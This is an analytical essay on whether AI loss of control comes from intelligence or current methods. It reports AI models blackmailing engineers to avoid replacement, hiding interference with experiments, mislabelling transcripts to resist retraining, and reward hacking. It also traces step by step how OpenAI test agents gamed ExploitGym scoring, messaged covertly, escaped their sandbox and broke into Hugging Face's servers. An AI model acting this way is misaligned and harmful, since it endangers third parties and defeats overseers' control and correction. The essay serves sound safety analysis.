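A pure predictor can easily be turned into an agent. A programmer could ask it which action is most likely to achieve some result, carry out the answer automatically and ask again. Bengio and colleagues worry about operators who would deploy dangerous systems on purpose. They suggest that people who build agents anyway should narrow what the system knows, limit what it can affect, shorten the period over which it can plan, and put a trustworthy guardrail over it. Replit could have used existing methods to limit what its agent could affect in 2025.

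### The organisation around the model

Nancy Leveson's STAMP (System-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes) treats safety as keeping a whole system within set limits. Analysts first list the losses they want to prevent and the hazardous states that could lead to them. They then map who or what gives orders to each part of the system and what information comes back. Finally, they identify orders that would be unsafe and work out how a person or machine might come to give them.

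Older methods of hazard analysis are used to find the part that broke. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* points out that with AI there may be no broken part, since a system can be hazardous even when every AI in it operates exactly as its developers trained it. In that case, the remedy is to change how the parts of the system are connected.

In the Replit case, Lemkin could enforce his freeze only by typing instructions to the agent, and he relied partly on the agent to learn what damage it had done. An engineer who holds this view would ask for a lock that Lemkin could set and a record of changes that the agent could not write to. They would also ask who at Replit had decided that test and live data could share a database, and what report might have made that person reconsider.

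In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) extend the approach to the companies that develop the models. They call for research on controlling agents, work to turn existing research into usable tools, and organisational changes to ensure that companies adopt them. They regard standards for how AI companies govern themselves as a key way to slow those companies down. They also admit that they had been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and had paid too little attention to risks that arise while a company is still developing and testing a model.

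Kapoor and Narayanan think known methods would have prevented the Hugging Face intrusion, but they also call the control of agents an unsolved problem that will need continued investment as capabilities advance. The STAMP paper is more limited in scope. It sets aside alignment and the question of whether companies should build more capable systems, and it leaves open whether the method would work for a superintelligence. The method maps how a system is controlled, and that map may be less useful if the system being controlled can study it.

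### "Grown, not built"

Many of the people who know the technology best say that nobody knows how to make the model itself dependable, not even a company that follows all this advice. *AI Developers Have Very Limited Ability to Control AIs*, a memo from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), attributes this to models being "grown" through automated processes rather than designed by hand.

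Its main example is Grok, the chatbot made by Elon Musk's company xAI. In 2025 the company instructed Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. Grok then called itself "MechaHitler" and posted antisemitic remarks. Musk said he had adjusted the instructions without success and complained that the problem was in the underlying model. MIRI concludes that developers in such cases can only fix one symptom at a time, with little understanding of the cause.

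Developers have said similar things about future systems. MIRI quotes OpenAI's 2023 statement that it had no solution for "steering or controlling a potentially superintelligent AI". In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem*, the Anthropic researcher Evan Hubinger (evhub, 2025) thought most current language models "pretty well aligned" but remained very worried about later ones. Cotra (2026) writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* that there are no settled methods for finding out whether increasingly powerful systems might try to undermine human control. She adds that when a model does well on a company's alignment tests, it is hard to tell whether training has just taught it to game them.

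These arguments concern particular methods rather than intelligence itself, since a different method might still work, and MIRI's own writers allow for that possibility. In *The Problem*, Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues (2025) predict human extinction if researchers build superintelligence "with anything like the field's current technical understanding or methods".

The argument is about the current methods of building and using AI systems, not one company's mistake. Before antiseptics, surgeons could not reliably prevent infection with the methods they had. Cleaner hospitals lost fewer patients, but even the cleanest could not promise a safe operation until better methods were developed. Surgeons still had to decide whether to operate, and knowing that infection was likely gave them a reason not to unless the patient badly needed it.

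"Grown" is accurate in that no engineer at xAI wrote a line of code telling Grok to praise Hitler, so there was no such line to delete. But the word describes the finished system better than the process of making it. People choose the text, tasks, rewards and tests, and decide when to release the system, which is why critics complain that calling it "grown" obscures the developers' role. Researchers can measure how much those choices matter.

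### Blackmail in sixteen models

In *Agentic Misalignment* (2025), Aengus Lynch and colleagues tested 16 models from several companies as agents inside fictional firms. In the best-known scenario, a model discovers that it is about to be taken offline and replaced, and that the engineer responsible is having an affair. It can threaten to expose him. Fortune (2025) reported these rates of blackmail for five of the models:

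| Model | Developer | Blackmail rate |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4 | Anthropic | 96% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Google | 96% |
| GPT-4.1 | OpenAI | 80% |
| Grok 3 Beta | xAI | 80% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | DeepSeek | 79% |

Some of the other eleven did it rarely or not at all. In a more extreme scenario, the models could let an executive die by cancelling an emergency alert, and MIRI quotes the finding that most were willing to take deliberate actions leading to death. Anthropic called the set-up "extremely contrived". The researchers had designed it so that harmful conduct was the only way for a model to avoid replacement or achieve its goal. The rates therefore show what models may do in such a situation, but give very little indication of how often it arises.

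Anthropic later investigated why its models had done this. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) considered three explanations: the company's training in good behaviour had accidentally encouraged blackmail, the behaviour had carried over from some other part of training, or the safety training had a gap. They concluded that the gap was largely responsible. Nearly all of Claude 4's safety training was ordinary chat without tools. When the model was put in charge of an email account, it seems to have treated the scenario as the opening of a dramatic story and fallen back on what it had learned from other stories about AI. In a related scenario, it misbehaved considerably more often when the researchers gave the AI a name other than Claude.

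To find out what would reduce misconduct, the researchers varied the further training of Claude Sonnet 4. They measured its average rate of misconduct in three tests, in which it could blackmail someone, sabotage research or frame someone for a crime. The rate was 22 per cent at the start. Training on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining temptations very similar to those in the tests reduced it only to 15 per cent. When the examples also included the assistant's ethical reasons for declining, the rate fell to about 3 per cent. A much smaller set of conversations, in which an assistant gives thoughtful advice to a user facing a dilemma, reduced the rate just as much, even though the conversations were nothing like the tests. In a separate experiment, training on documents about the principles Anthropic wants Claude to follow, combined with stories about well-behaved AIs, cut the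 blackmail rate from 65 to 19 per cent.

This is good evidence for the specific-design claim because changing the training of the same underlying model changed its behavior. Both models used in most of the experiments had also finished their initial training before the blackmail study came out, so they could not have learned about the test from published accounts.

According to heise's *Anthropic finds answer*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has received a perfect score on the original test. For some of these models, the score is weaker evidence of good behavior than it appears. Anthropic trained Sonnet 4.5 on scenarios resembling the test, and its blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from that training, it still misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which was not trained on such scenarios.

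New scenarios have revealed new failures. In *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, Lynch, Hughes and colleagues (2026) put models from six companies in charge of an experiment that each model had reason to object to. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro interfered in nearly every run and hid what it had done in more than half of them. Most of the others also interfered in some runs, but told the team. The researchers warn against ranking the models on these results because they ran each one only 20 times and developed the scenario by testing it on particular models, including Gemini 3.1 Pro.

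### When cheating spreads

Training can cause harm directly, as well as fail to prevent it. In *Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (2025), Monte MacDiarmid and colleagues at Anthropic gave a model information about how to cheat on programming tasks, then trained it by reward on tasks where cheating worked. The model learned to cheat, as they expected, but it also began to do things that nobody had rewarded, such as cooperating with malicious users, faking good behaviour and trying to sabotage AI safety research. Ordinary safety training through chat made the model behave well in chat, but it still misbehaved when it worked as an agent. Kutasov and colleagues found much the same gap.

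One surprisingly simple remedy was to change the training instructions to describe cheating as acceptable. The model still cheated, but the cheating largely stopped leading to other kinds of misconduct. A plausible explanation is that rewarding a model for breaking a rule teaches it to break rules more generally, while rewarding it for something it is allowed to do does not.

These results support both the current-methods claim and the specific-design claim. Training by reward produced behaviour that nobody intended or could easily have predicted, and a choice about how to carry out that training removed most of it. But the researchers only knew what to change after they had seen the behaviour. Kutasov and colleagues also doubt that this kind of spillover caused the blackmail in Claude 4, so the two studies seem to describe different routes to misconduct rather than confirm each other.

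### Do abler models fail more single-mindedly?

The general claim pictures a system that grows more determined as it grows more capable. Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, tested part of that picture by asking whether models fail consistently or at random. They split a model's error into two parts:

error = bias² + variance.

Suppose two faulty thermostats are always three degrees off. One is always too warm, while the other is too warm half the time and too cold the other half. Both have an average squared error of 9, but the first thermostat's error is all bias and the second's is all variance. Hägele and colleagues call the share of error that comes from variance "error-incoherence", which is 0 for the first thermostat and 1 for the second. A system pursuing the wrong goal should resemble the first thermostat.

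They usually ran each task at least 30 times per model, using Claude Sonnet 4, OpenAI's o3-mini and o4-mini, and the Qwen3 models. The tasks included science questions, software repairs and questions on topics such as being disconnected. Sonnet 4 answered one question about disconnection differently almost every time. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the share of their error that came from variance. Larger Qwen3 models failed more consistently on easy questions and less consistently on the hardest ones, though the trend on the hardest questions was noisy.

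Hägele and colleagues expect future AI to cause something like industrial accidents more often than it steadily pursues a goal that nobody gave it. Their finding is some evidence, though not strong evidence, against the idea that single-mindedness simply comes with ability. Incoherence is measured as a share of error, so it can rise while both kinds of error shrink. The tasks also had correct answers, and the code was scored by which software tests it passed. A system that pursued an unwanted goal by a different route each time might look incoherent under that scoring. The largest Qwen3 model in the study is also small compared with today's leading systems. Accidents can be catastrophic too, so a company that accepted the finding would still need the barriers that safety engineers recommend.

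### Low risk because of limited ability

If design already kept the leading models in check, assessments of their risk should show it. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argued that the risk of catastrophe from misalignment in the company's models was low. Its reasons were that the models were unlikely to have strong abilities to act covertly, that severe hidden misalignment was very unlikely, and that safeguards would probably limit the harm if something did go wrong.

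METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed the argument in October. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) gave their best guess that the risk was indeed low, but they attributed this mainly to the models' limited capabilities and less to the safeguards and alignment training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that its methods would detect a higher risk. Examples withheld from the public version led them to think Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested.

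METR's review was fairly light and relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review, though METR states that the company redacted nothing and that the conclusions did not change. A year earlier, METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025) had also relied on the limited capabilities of the models concerned, Claude Opus 4 and 4.1.

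A toddler can't drive, so the family car still being parked at home doesn't show whether the parents keep the keys somewhere sensible. Similarly, METR's judgment means that the present low risk is poor evidence that Anthropic's design choices have succeeded, though it doesn't show that they have failed. The reason for the low risk also weakens with each more capable model. Anthropic lists the possibility that capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale" among the report's limitations.

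### Intelligence or shared methods?

Models from five companies all resorted to blackmail, but the cause may be less general than intelligence because the models have much else in common. Their developers trained them on much of the same text and then with similar kinds of reward, and Lynch's team gave them the same test. Anthropic, as heise quotes it, believes the original cause of the blackmail was "internet text portraying AI as evil and self-preserving". Every leading company trains on internet text, so if Anthropic is right, the similar rates reflect shared training data.

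Shared circumstances can mislead in the same way. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems. All four happened during tests built by the same outside partner, which had told Claude it was in a simulation without internet access, although a misconfiguration had left it connected. The incidents are therefore not four independent signs of what capable AI does. However, the misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real systems, but does not by itself explain what they did there. According to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (2026), the company later walked back a letter to Congress that had called such incidents "best understood as a consequence of the misconfiguration".

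Differences in behaviour between models suggest that design is the cause, especially when the differences are between companies. Lynch, Hughes and colleagues asked models to judge whether another AI had obeyed its operator. In every transcript, that AI had refused on ethical grounds, so the correct label was "non-compliant". When told that this label would be used to train such refusals out of future models, Claude Opus 4.8 gave the wrong label 74 per cent of the time. When the researchers reversed the consequence, it did so 3 per cent of the time. Other recent Claude models followed the same pattern, while several equally modern models from other companies mislabelled far less often. If general ability caused the behaviour, it should be common in those models too. The comparison isn't entirely fair, because the researchers chose transcripts in which a Claude model had refused over issues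 that Claude models tend to treat as morally important. Other companies' models might mislabel transcripts about issues that they tend to treat as important.

To separate intelligence from method, researchers would have to vary one while holding the other fixed, and two studies have begun to do this. Hägele and colleagues compared models of different sizes within one family. Kutasov and colleagues varied the later training of a single model, which had a large effect on how often it misbehaved, so ability alone does not determine that rate. But every model in both studies began by learning to predict text, so neither study can show what a fundamentally different method would do.

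The missing experiment would compare two equally capable agents, one built by today's methods and the other by a different method, such as Russell's. Both would need the same tools and access, and would take the same tests, which neither had seen in training. Researchers would then repeat the comparison with more capable pairs. If both kinds of agent resisted correction more often as they became more capable, that would strongly support the general claim. If only the first kind did, the problem would be current methods. If careful training could make even the first kind dependable at every level of capability, the explanation would be what particular developers had done. A Scientist AI could not replace Russell's agent in this experiment, because the general claim is about systems that pursue goals, and a system without goals cannot be a counterexample to it.

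Even this experiment would have a weakness, because a more capable agent is also more likely to recognise a test and change its behaviour. The experiment can't be run yet, since nobody has built the second agent. The companies best able to build it are increasingly focused on generalist agents, as Bengio and colleagues observe, and they make those agents with existing methods.

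## The claim that such systems will be built anyway

Companies keep improving AI agents by existing methods, and a common defence of this is that if one company held back, another would build the same thing. This is a claim about what people will do, so evidence that the systems would be hard to control does not support it.

The claim that nobody could control such a system if somebody built it is conditional, like the title of Yudkowsky and Soares's book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. It gives people a reason not to build one. The forecast that somebody will build one anyway suggests that a ban would fail. People who argue for a ban because they think the systems would be uncontrollable therefore have to deny that such systems are certain to be built. Someone who accepts both claims should give up on a ban and fund efforts to limit the damage instead.

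People confuse the two claims partly because both sound like warnings. In May 2023, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and more than 350 others signed a statement ranking the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war (Goudarzi, 2023). A pandemic can start without anyone deciding anything, but AI, like nuclear war, depends on people's decisions. Some of the signatories ran the companies that would make those decisions.

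### Does technology steer itself?

The belief that technology follows its own course is much older than AI. It is usually called technological determinism, a term that covers two ideas. Pérez-Urbina (2025), in *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, defines it as the belief that technology is the main driver of social change, and adds that its adherents often portray technology as unstoppable. The claim that such AI systems will be built anyway depends on the second idea, that the technology itself is bound to come. This doesn't follow from the first idea. A historian could attribute the spread of literacy chiefly to the printing press and still think that Europe might have gone another century without one.

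The political theorist Langdon Winner examined that idea in *Autonomous Technology* (1977). He took seriously the widespread feeling that technology had got out of hand, but looked for the explanation in how people and institutions live with their machines. He described a pattern he called reverse adaptation, in which people adjust their goals to suit their tools. He also read Mary Shelley's *Frankenstein* as the story of an inventor who makes something powerful and then refuses to look after it. On that reading, the creature gets out of control because its maker abandons it, so the loss of control does not excuse the maker.

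Barkett (2026), in *The Compulsory Imaginary*, finds determinism in two essays from autumn 2024, Altman's *The Intelligence Age* (about 1,000 words) and *Machines of Loving Grace* (about 10,000) by Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic. Barkett's method is close reading, with attention to what the wording takes for granted. Altman lists the Stone, Agricultural and Industrial Ages and puts the Intelligence Age next, as if it were the next stop on a railway line. He also compresses an entire history of rival research programmes and enormous investment into three words, "deep learning worked". (Barkett calls this a passive construction. It isn't one, but it does leave out everybody who made deep learning work.)

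Barkett's evidence about Amodei is weaker. In the main passage Barkett relies on, Amodei describes democracy and the rule of law as where humanity was already heading, "if not inevitably, then at least as a statistical tendency". This hedged claim about politics doesn't imply that somebody was bound to build advanced AI. Even Altman describes the path to the Intelligence Age as "paved with compute, energy, and human will", and people can withhold that will.

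Pérez-Urbina coded a larger collection sentence by sentence, covering 14 texts published between 2017 and 2025 by seven AI executives and investors. Ten of the 14 combined a near-utopian future with technology as the main or inevitable driver of progress. Since "main" and "inevitable" share a code, this doesn't show how many of the texts called anything inevitable. The writers also differed widely. The venture capitalist Marc Andreessen praised technology almost without reservation, while a 2023 text by Amodei leaned heavily the other way. Pérez-Urbina classes *Machines of Loving Grace* as tempered optimism, with passages that dispute that technology inevitably drives progress. Two scholars have therefore reached nearly opposite conclusions about whether the same essay treats the future as settled, and neither measured what readers took from it.

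*The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) argues that opponents of these executives may be determinists too. The paper compares one text from each of three camps: MIRI's *The Problem*, Andreessen's *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto*, and the research philosophy of DAIR, an institute concerned with the harms AI already does. In the paper's reading, each text treats AI's future as fixed unless people adopt the remedy it recommends. MIRI recommends a global off switch, Andreessen free markets, and DAIR community control.

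That "unless" makes the claim conditional. A doctor who says that a patient will die without an operation is not a fatalist. MIRI would have no reason to ask for an off switch if it thought nobody could use one, and DAIR explicitly defends the choice not to build. The three texts share the premise that present incentives lead to a particular outcome if nobody interferes. This premise is much weaker than the arrival claim, and it leaves the people who could interfere responsible for whether they do.

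Governments sometimes go further and describe AI as inevitable. Oldenburg and Papyshev cite a 2022 study that found this claim in policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. The claim is odd coming from governments, since they are among the few bodies that could prevent AI's development. Such claims can also be self-fulfilling. Barkett points to research on technological expectations which found that promising a technology attracts the money, talent and legitimacy needed to deliver it.

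### The pause letter and the reply

The two meanings of "out of control" appear in a single sentence of the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023). This open letter asked all AI laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months. It described the laboratories as "locked in an out-of-control race" to build digital minds that nobody, including their creators, could reliably control. A company can decide to leave such a race, but the digital minds would be harder to stop if the letter was right about them.

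The letter went on to treat the race as something people could stop. It called for a public, verifiable pause, which governments should impose if the companies wouldn't agree, and pointed out that society had paused other technologies. The letter therefore warned that the machines might be uncontrollable but denied that they were certain to be built, as an argument for a pause must.

The letter cited *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, a 2021 paper on the environmental impact and biases of large language models. Within days its authors, Timnit Gebru, Emily Bender, Angelina McMillan-Major and Margaret Mitchell, replied in DAIR's *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*. They argued that the harms of AI "follow from the acts of people and corporations deploying automated systems", and objected to the signatories' hope that a pause would give society time to adapt. In a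 passage quoted in PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development*, they wrote that the race was "not a preordained path where our only choice is how fast to run". They saw it as a set of decisions made for profit. They wanted machines to work for people, and their objection to rearranging society to suit machines is close to Winner's worry about reverse adaptation.

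The critics were a little unfair to the letter, which had not described the path as preordained and had called for "liability for AI-caused harm". According to Fox Business' *Tech experts slam letter calling for AI pause that cited their research*, they agreed with several of its recommendations, including watermarks to distinguish synthetic media from real. They disagreed more deeply about where the danger lay. The critics dismissed powerful digital minds as imaginary, and Mitchell, by then at Hugging Face according to Reuters' *AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*, complained that the letter took questionable ideas as given.

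The danger is harder to call imaginary after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in 2026, but the critics' point about responsibility never depended on AI being weak. If a product can break into another company's systems, there is more reason to ask what its maker decided. Rehak (2025) argues in *AI Narrative Breakdown* that describing an AI system as an agent diverts attention from the organisations that build or deploy it. Talk of an unstoppable race can divert attention from a whole industry in the same way, by presenting companies' actions as events they can't control.

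### "If we don't build it, someone worse will"

A company doesn't need to believe in a law of history to excuse itself. It can use a more modest argument about its own replaceability:

1. If our company does not build the system, another company will.
2. The other company's system would be at least as dangerous as ours.
3. So our building it makes things no worse, and may make them better.
4. It is not wrong to do something that makes things no worse.

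The claim that another company will build such systems anyway leaves out the timing. If the nearest rival is six months behind, a company that stops delays them by up to six months. That delay is of little use if no method could ever control such systems, but it could be very useful if the problem lies in current methods and researchers are looking for better ones.

A company that justifies building a system by pointing to a more dangerous rival is assuming that it matters who builds it. The company can't consistently also claim that capable systems escape control however people build them, because then its own system would escape too, however careful the company was. Its justification makes sense only if careful design makes a difference, so a company that relies on it has little reason to object when people ask about its own design choices.

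The step to "no worse" contains another assumption, that the company's system would replace its rival's. Usually both companies build. Suppose a careful company's system has a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster and its rival's has a 15 per cent chance. If only the rival builds, the risk is 15 per cent. If both build, and the chances are independent, it is

1 − (0.90 × 0.85) = 23.5 per cent.

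The careful company could still reduce the total risk if it cut its rival's risk from 15 per cent to below about 5.6 per cent, perhaps by sharing its methods, or if its own system kept the rival's system from being used at all. The figures are invented, but whatever the figures, adding a fairly safe system to a dangerous one does not by itself reduce the danger.

The philosopher Jonathan Glover examines the moral premise in *It Makes No Difference Whether or Not I Do It* (1975). One of his examples is a scientist who takes a job developing chemical and biological weapons because the work will go ahead with or without him. Glover distinguishes acts that make no difference from acts that make a difference too small to notice. In his best-known case, a hundred armed bandits each steal a different villager's lunch of a hundred beans. The next week, each bandit takes one bean from each of the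 hundred villagers. The villagers go just as hungry, but none of them would notice what any one bandit took. Glover argues that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm. A dozen companies that each bring a dangerous system forward by a few weeks would be in much the same position as the bandits in the second week.

The excuse is harder to reject when a perfect substitute is available, because the harm really would be the same without you. Glover gave great weight to consequences, so he took the excuse seriously where it was literally true, though he noted that an act can have side effects, such as encouraging others to join in. People who give more weight to what a person does will be less willing to accept it. If a getaway driver proves that the gang had another driver waiting, he shows at most that the robbery didn't depend on him, and he still has to answer for taking part.

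### Two companies that cite each other

Suppose that only two companies can build a dangerous system, and each says it must go on because the other will. Each may be right if the other's plans are fixed, but only because the other is acting on the same excuse. One company may be unable to prevent the system by stopping alone, but if both stopped, nobody would build it, so it is false that the system will arrive whatever anyone decides.

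Whether they could stop together depends on what each would prefer if the other stopped. If each would still prefer to keep going, they are in a prisoner's dilemma and need an enforceable agreement. If each would prefer to stop too, they are in what game theorists call an assurance game, and each mainly needs proof that the other has stopped.

In 2026, real companies behaved at least partly like players in an assurance game. In July, more than 1,200 employees of leading laboratories, including Amodei and OpenAI's chief scientist, signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They said that the world "lacks the technical and governance tools to deliberately pace frontier-wide progress" and asked the US government to support an international effort to develop them. *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026) reports that they did not ask any company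 to slow down immediately. Experts told Nolan that no company could credibly slow down alone, because it would risk losing ground to less cautious rivals. They thought the laboratories wanted neutral rules and someone to check that everyone followed them.

By September the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI were openly calling for a slowdown, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development*. *Sam Altman backs Dario Amodei's call to slow down* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Altman said OpenAI would match a commitment Anthropic had made on evaluators, and that Amodei wanted a waiver from US antitrust law so that competitors could coordinate. One company's restraint can therefore change what the other promises. But matching a promise about evaluators is a much smaller step than halting a training run, and Umoh observes in *AI leaders are warning the race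 is dangerous* that these leaders keep racing to make the technology more powerful.

Even if the offers were partly for show, they weaken the excuse. Two companies that have both said they want to slow down can't simply keep citing each other as the reason they don't, so they have to say what else is stopping them. They might point to antitrust law, which Congress can change, or to a lack of verification, which they could help remedy by opening their training runs to inspectors. The remaining answer is that somebody else would carry on.

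### How certain is arrival?

People who claim that such systems will be built anyway usually name China as the country that would build them. In Das (2026), *OpenAI, Anthropic Urge AI Slowdown; But Will It Happen?*, one reply to the companies' appeals is "You cannot stop these models from getting better", and it adds that if the US stops, "then maybe China will go ahead". The reply shifts from certainty to possibility, as does much of the argument that these systems are inevitable. The Council on Foreign Relations' *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* more cautiously suggests that competing incentives could make a slowdown unlikely.

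The argument that such systems will be built doesn't depend on any particular rival, though. As chips and algorithms improve, the cost of reaching a given level of ability falls, so more developers can reach it. The best open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, are only some months behind the best closed ones, and nobody can recall them once they are released. It takes only one developer to build a dangerous system. If each developer able to do so has a 95 per cent chance of holding back, independently of the others, the chance that all *n* of them hold back is 0.95 to the power *n*. That is 77 per cent with five developers and about 8 per cent with fifty.

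This is a good argument, and it has undermined at least one earlier reply. The Future of Life Institute's *FAQs about FLI's Open Letter* (2023) assured readers that six months was too short for others to catch up. That is no longer reassuring, because open-weight models are now some months behind the leading models.

But developers don't decide independently, although the calculation assumes they do. Their most advanced chips come from very few suppliers. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the finest circuits, and one Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the chips. Governments that control those exports can hold back many developers at once. Followers may also slow down when leaders do, since copying a result is easier than finding it first. Chip controls become less effective as the number of chips needed falls, so they are better at delaying such systems than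 at preventing them. A delay is still worthwhile if researchers use it to learn how to control the systems. The *Statement on Superintelligence*, which calls for a prohibition, and OpenAI's proposal for agreed limits on capability both assume that people can still choose whether to build such systems.

Past restraint is encouraging, but the precedents are not very close to AI. The institute's preferred example is the 1975 Asilomar conference, where scientists who had halted some experiments with recombinant DNA agreed on which to prohibit and on rules for the rest. They were a small community with far less money at stake than AI companies have. The letter's own examples are human cloning, changes to the human germline, gain-of-function research (which can make viruses more dangerous) and eugenics. The US government paused funding for some gain-of-function work in 2014 and lifted the pause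 three years later. Many countries practised eugenics for decades before giving it up. None of these offered a company or an army the advantages that AI does.

The restraint was not always complete. In 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited as embryos, despite a broad scientific consensus against doing so. A court sent him to prison, and the Chinese authorities did not take the births as evidence that gene-edited babies were inevitable and that clinics should be allowed to offer them.

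## One event, several explanations: the Hugging Face intrusion of July 2026

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing got out of their test environment, reached the internet and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Commentators offered several incompatible explanations before the end of the month. OpenAI and a team of outside investigators then published long accounts of what the agents had done, so readers can check those explanations against the record.

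### From a missing file to a break-in

The trouble began two months earlier, on tasks unrelated to hacking. According to OpenAI's August technical report, an agent in training on 8 May had to complete a spreadsheet using files on Google Drive, but it had no internet access. It tried to reach the files through Artifactory, a store of software packages that OpenAI ran for its agents. The attempt failed but left a file in the store. On 12 May another agent, which needed a missing file about proteins, left a note there asking any agent that had the file to upload it.

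Other agents found such notes and added their own. OpenAI had given them all the same login, so they could do this without breaking into anything. The store could reach the internet to download packages, and by 26 May agents had found a way to make it fetch other things. In *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a post that accompanied the report, OpenAI admits that an internal team noticed some of this in late May. The leaders who later handled the security response did not know about the message board.

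On 26 June agents took administrator control of the store. They were running ExploitGym, a test in which a model must turn a known software flaw into a working attack and retrieve a hidden string, called a flag, as proof. A monitoring tool raised an alert the next day. Staff on call traced the activity to the test, saw that agents were using the store as a message board, and advised that nobody needed to stop the run. The run continued until the agents' activity crashed the store on 4 July. OpenAI took the store offline, closed the routes it knew about, and rebuilt the store, which wiped the messages. Cyber testing resumed on 7 July.

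Just after midnight, agents got back onto the internet by another route. That evening an agent stuck on an impossible task started a new message board, writing its messages as folder names. Within three hours 53 agents had posted 1,188 messages. On 10 July one of them found working logins that Hugging Face users had left exposed online. The next day agents used these logins, together with previously unknown flaws in Hugging Face's own software, to run commands on its servers. In under 13 hours they went from a foothold in one place to administrator-level access across several clusters of machines. They also copied some private data and four private code repositories.

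OpenAI did not stop the attack. Most of it ended at about 01:30 on 12 July, when a large share of the agents stopped running at the same moment, for reasons the outside investigators could not establish. Hugging Face shut out the rest on 13 July. It used a Chinese open-source model in its defence, according to Sherman's *What the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident reveals about US-China AI interdependence* (2026). When Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion on 16 July, it had reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events but did not know whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

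On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected its data. It linked the intrusion to its own agents on the 20th, after an alert about agents attacking its internal systems, and told the public on the 21st. Fifteen attorneys general have since told OpenAI to preserve evidence (Gravestein, 2026, *The Great Misalignment*), and two members of Congress introduced an AI Kill Switch Act (thezvi, *AI #179 Part 2*).

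### What the outside investigators found

OpenAI invited three researchers from METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents (1,206, according to CPO Magazine) had posted more than 70,000 messages and files while using the main message board. About 700 of them had taken part in the attack. About 95 per cent ran on a research model that OpenAI never intended to release, and the rest ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, which is on sale to the public.

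OpenAI limited the investigation by Wijk and colleagues to the period from 26 June to 13 July and could redact what they wrote. They could not run the research model, which OpenAI had locked away. Their remit excluded the causes in training, the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and the company's handling of the event. They had only six days on the premises and over a thousand transcripts, most of them extremely long, so they gave most of the reading to AI agents. Those agents ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the attack, and the investigators could not rule out that it had misled them. They established that their records covered a little over 90 per cent of the activity on the board, so their figures for its size are much more reliable than their account of motives.

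Within hours of starting the board, the agents had worked out how ExploitGym generates its flags, so they had the answers. The test's published paper described a check on how an agent had obtained its flag, but OpenAI's version had no such check, and any of the agents could have passed by handing in the answer. Instead, hundreds of them spent days looking for ways to fool the check described in the paper, and broke into Hugging Face largely to find information about it. Of 100 agents that joined in the busiest hour, 97 gave the scoring system as one reason in their written reasoning, and 89 gave solutions or records of earlier attempts. The analysis classed the scoring system as the main motive for about 60 of them, and solutions or records for about 30.

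### Explanations in the first week

OpenAI's first explanation, on 21 July, placed the cause in the models. The company wrote that they had been "hyperfocused on finding a solution for ExploitGym" and had gone to "extreme lengths to achieve a rather narrow testing goal" (OpenAI, 2026). It also disclosed that it had left its usual safeguards off to measure how well the models could hack. It did not mention the impossible tasks or the June alert, though it may not have worked out everything that had happened by then. The statement did not use the word "rogue", although *OpenAI says its AI model went rogue and hacked startup* (Fatimah, 2026) attributed the word to OpenAI the next day.

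Two experts quoted in the Associated Press' *OpenAI blamed a hacking event on its AI models going rogue* (2026) disagreed about this emphasis. Hannes Cools, a social scientist at the University of Amsterdam, thought describing the AI as acting on its own understated OpenAI's responsibility. "It is a human decision to switch off specific safeguards," he said. Colin Shea-Blymyer, who studies cybersecurity at Georgetown University, stressed that the AI "went off and did this hack all by itself", and called it the highest level of autonomy yet seen in a language model's cyber operations.

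Both were right about those points, which are compatible, but each also made a claim that later evidence contradicts. Cools added that the AI had followed specific instructions in its prompt, but Wijk and colleagues found that the instructions allowed the agents to use only one specified flaw in the target software. Shea-Blymyer compared the test to locking a student in a room with orders to do bad things. The comparison fits ExploitGym, but the agents that left the first notes in May were working on spreadsheets and proteins.

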